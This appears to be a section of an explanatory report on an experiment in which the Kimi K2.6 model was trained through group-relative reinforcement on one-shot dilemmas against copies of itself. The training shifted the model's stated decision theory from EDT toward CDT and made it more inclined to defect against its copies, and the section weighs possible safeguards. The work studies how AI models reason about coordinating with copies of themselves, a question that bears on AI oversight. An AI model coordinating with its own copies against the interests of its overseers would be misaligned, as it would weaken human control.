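### Training a model against its own copies

Training can also change how a model approaches these games. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether training models to play against each other might make them favor CDT more generally. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

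They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two market stalls choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, two writers each compose a haiku, and their scores depend on whether the poems mention a river. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognized the game anyway.

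At each of 70 training steps, Kimi gave 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15. The training then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a proportion c of a large group cooperates. The scores are then:

- **Cooperators:** c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1
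- **Defectors:** c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c
- **Group average:** c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

| Proportion cooperating | Cooperators score | Defectors score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Defectors always score c above the average, and cooperators score 1 − c below it. Training therefore makes defection more common at every step, even though this lowers the average score towards 0. If everyone cooperated, each would score 1.

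This happens because the training compares responses within a group. Each response faces nearly the same set of opponents, so the comparison holds the others' moves fixed, as CDT does. If all 16 responses cooperate, each scores the average, and the training has nothing to reinforce. If one defects instead, it scores 2 while the others score about 0.87, so the training reinforces defection.

EDT might not recommend cooperating here either. Two instances with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but chance can still lead them to different moves. If a model knew this probability exactly, its own move would be no evidence about its copy's, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it thought every probability equally likely, it would expect its copy to match its move with probability 2/3, as in Hofstadter's game, but with these payoffs EDT recommends cooperating only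 if that probability is more than 3/4. EDT clearly recommends cooperating if the model thinks it and its copies almost always make the same choice.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. About 32% of the EDT-only answers switched. Only three of the 24 were about dilemmas against copies, so the change reached well beyond the games it was trained on. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the competence questions correctly, which suggests it had changed its attitude without losing its understanding of the theories.

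Kimi's answers after training weren't entirely consistent. It never called cooperating with a twin irrational before training, but did so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many people favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in this dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect as easily as possible, and they think ordinary training is very unlikely to include such direct copies of the dilemma. Training on more varied games between models might push them towards CDT more weakly, but companies might also do far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they think companies might easily be able to reverse it with other training.

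One possible safeguard is to teach a model to follow the policy that would give the highest average payoff if all its copies followed it. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this policy is to cooperate every time, so there are no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 2, copies that each cooperate with probability q get 3q − 2q² on average, which is highest when q is 75%. Some of the 32 prompts gave a lone defector 10, which lowers the best q to about 56%. In both cases, copies following the best policy would sometimes defect, and the training would reinforce those defections until the model always defected. The researchers suggest giving the model a random number generator, so that it can follow such a policy without randomizing its own choices.
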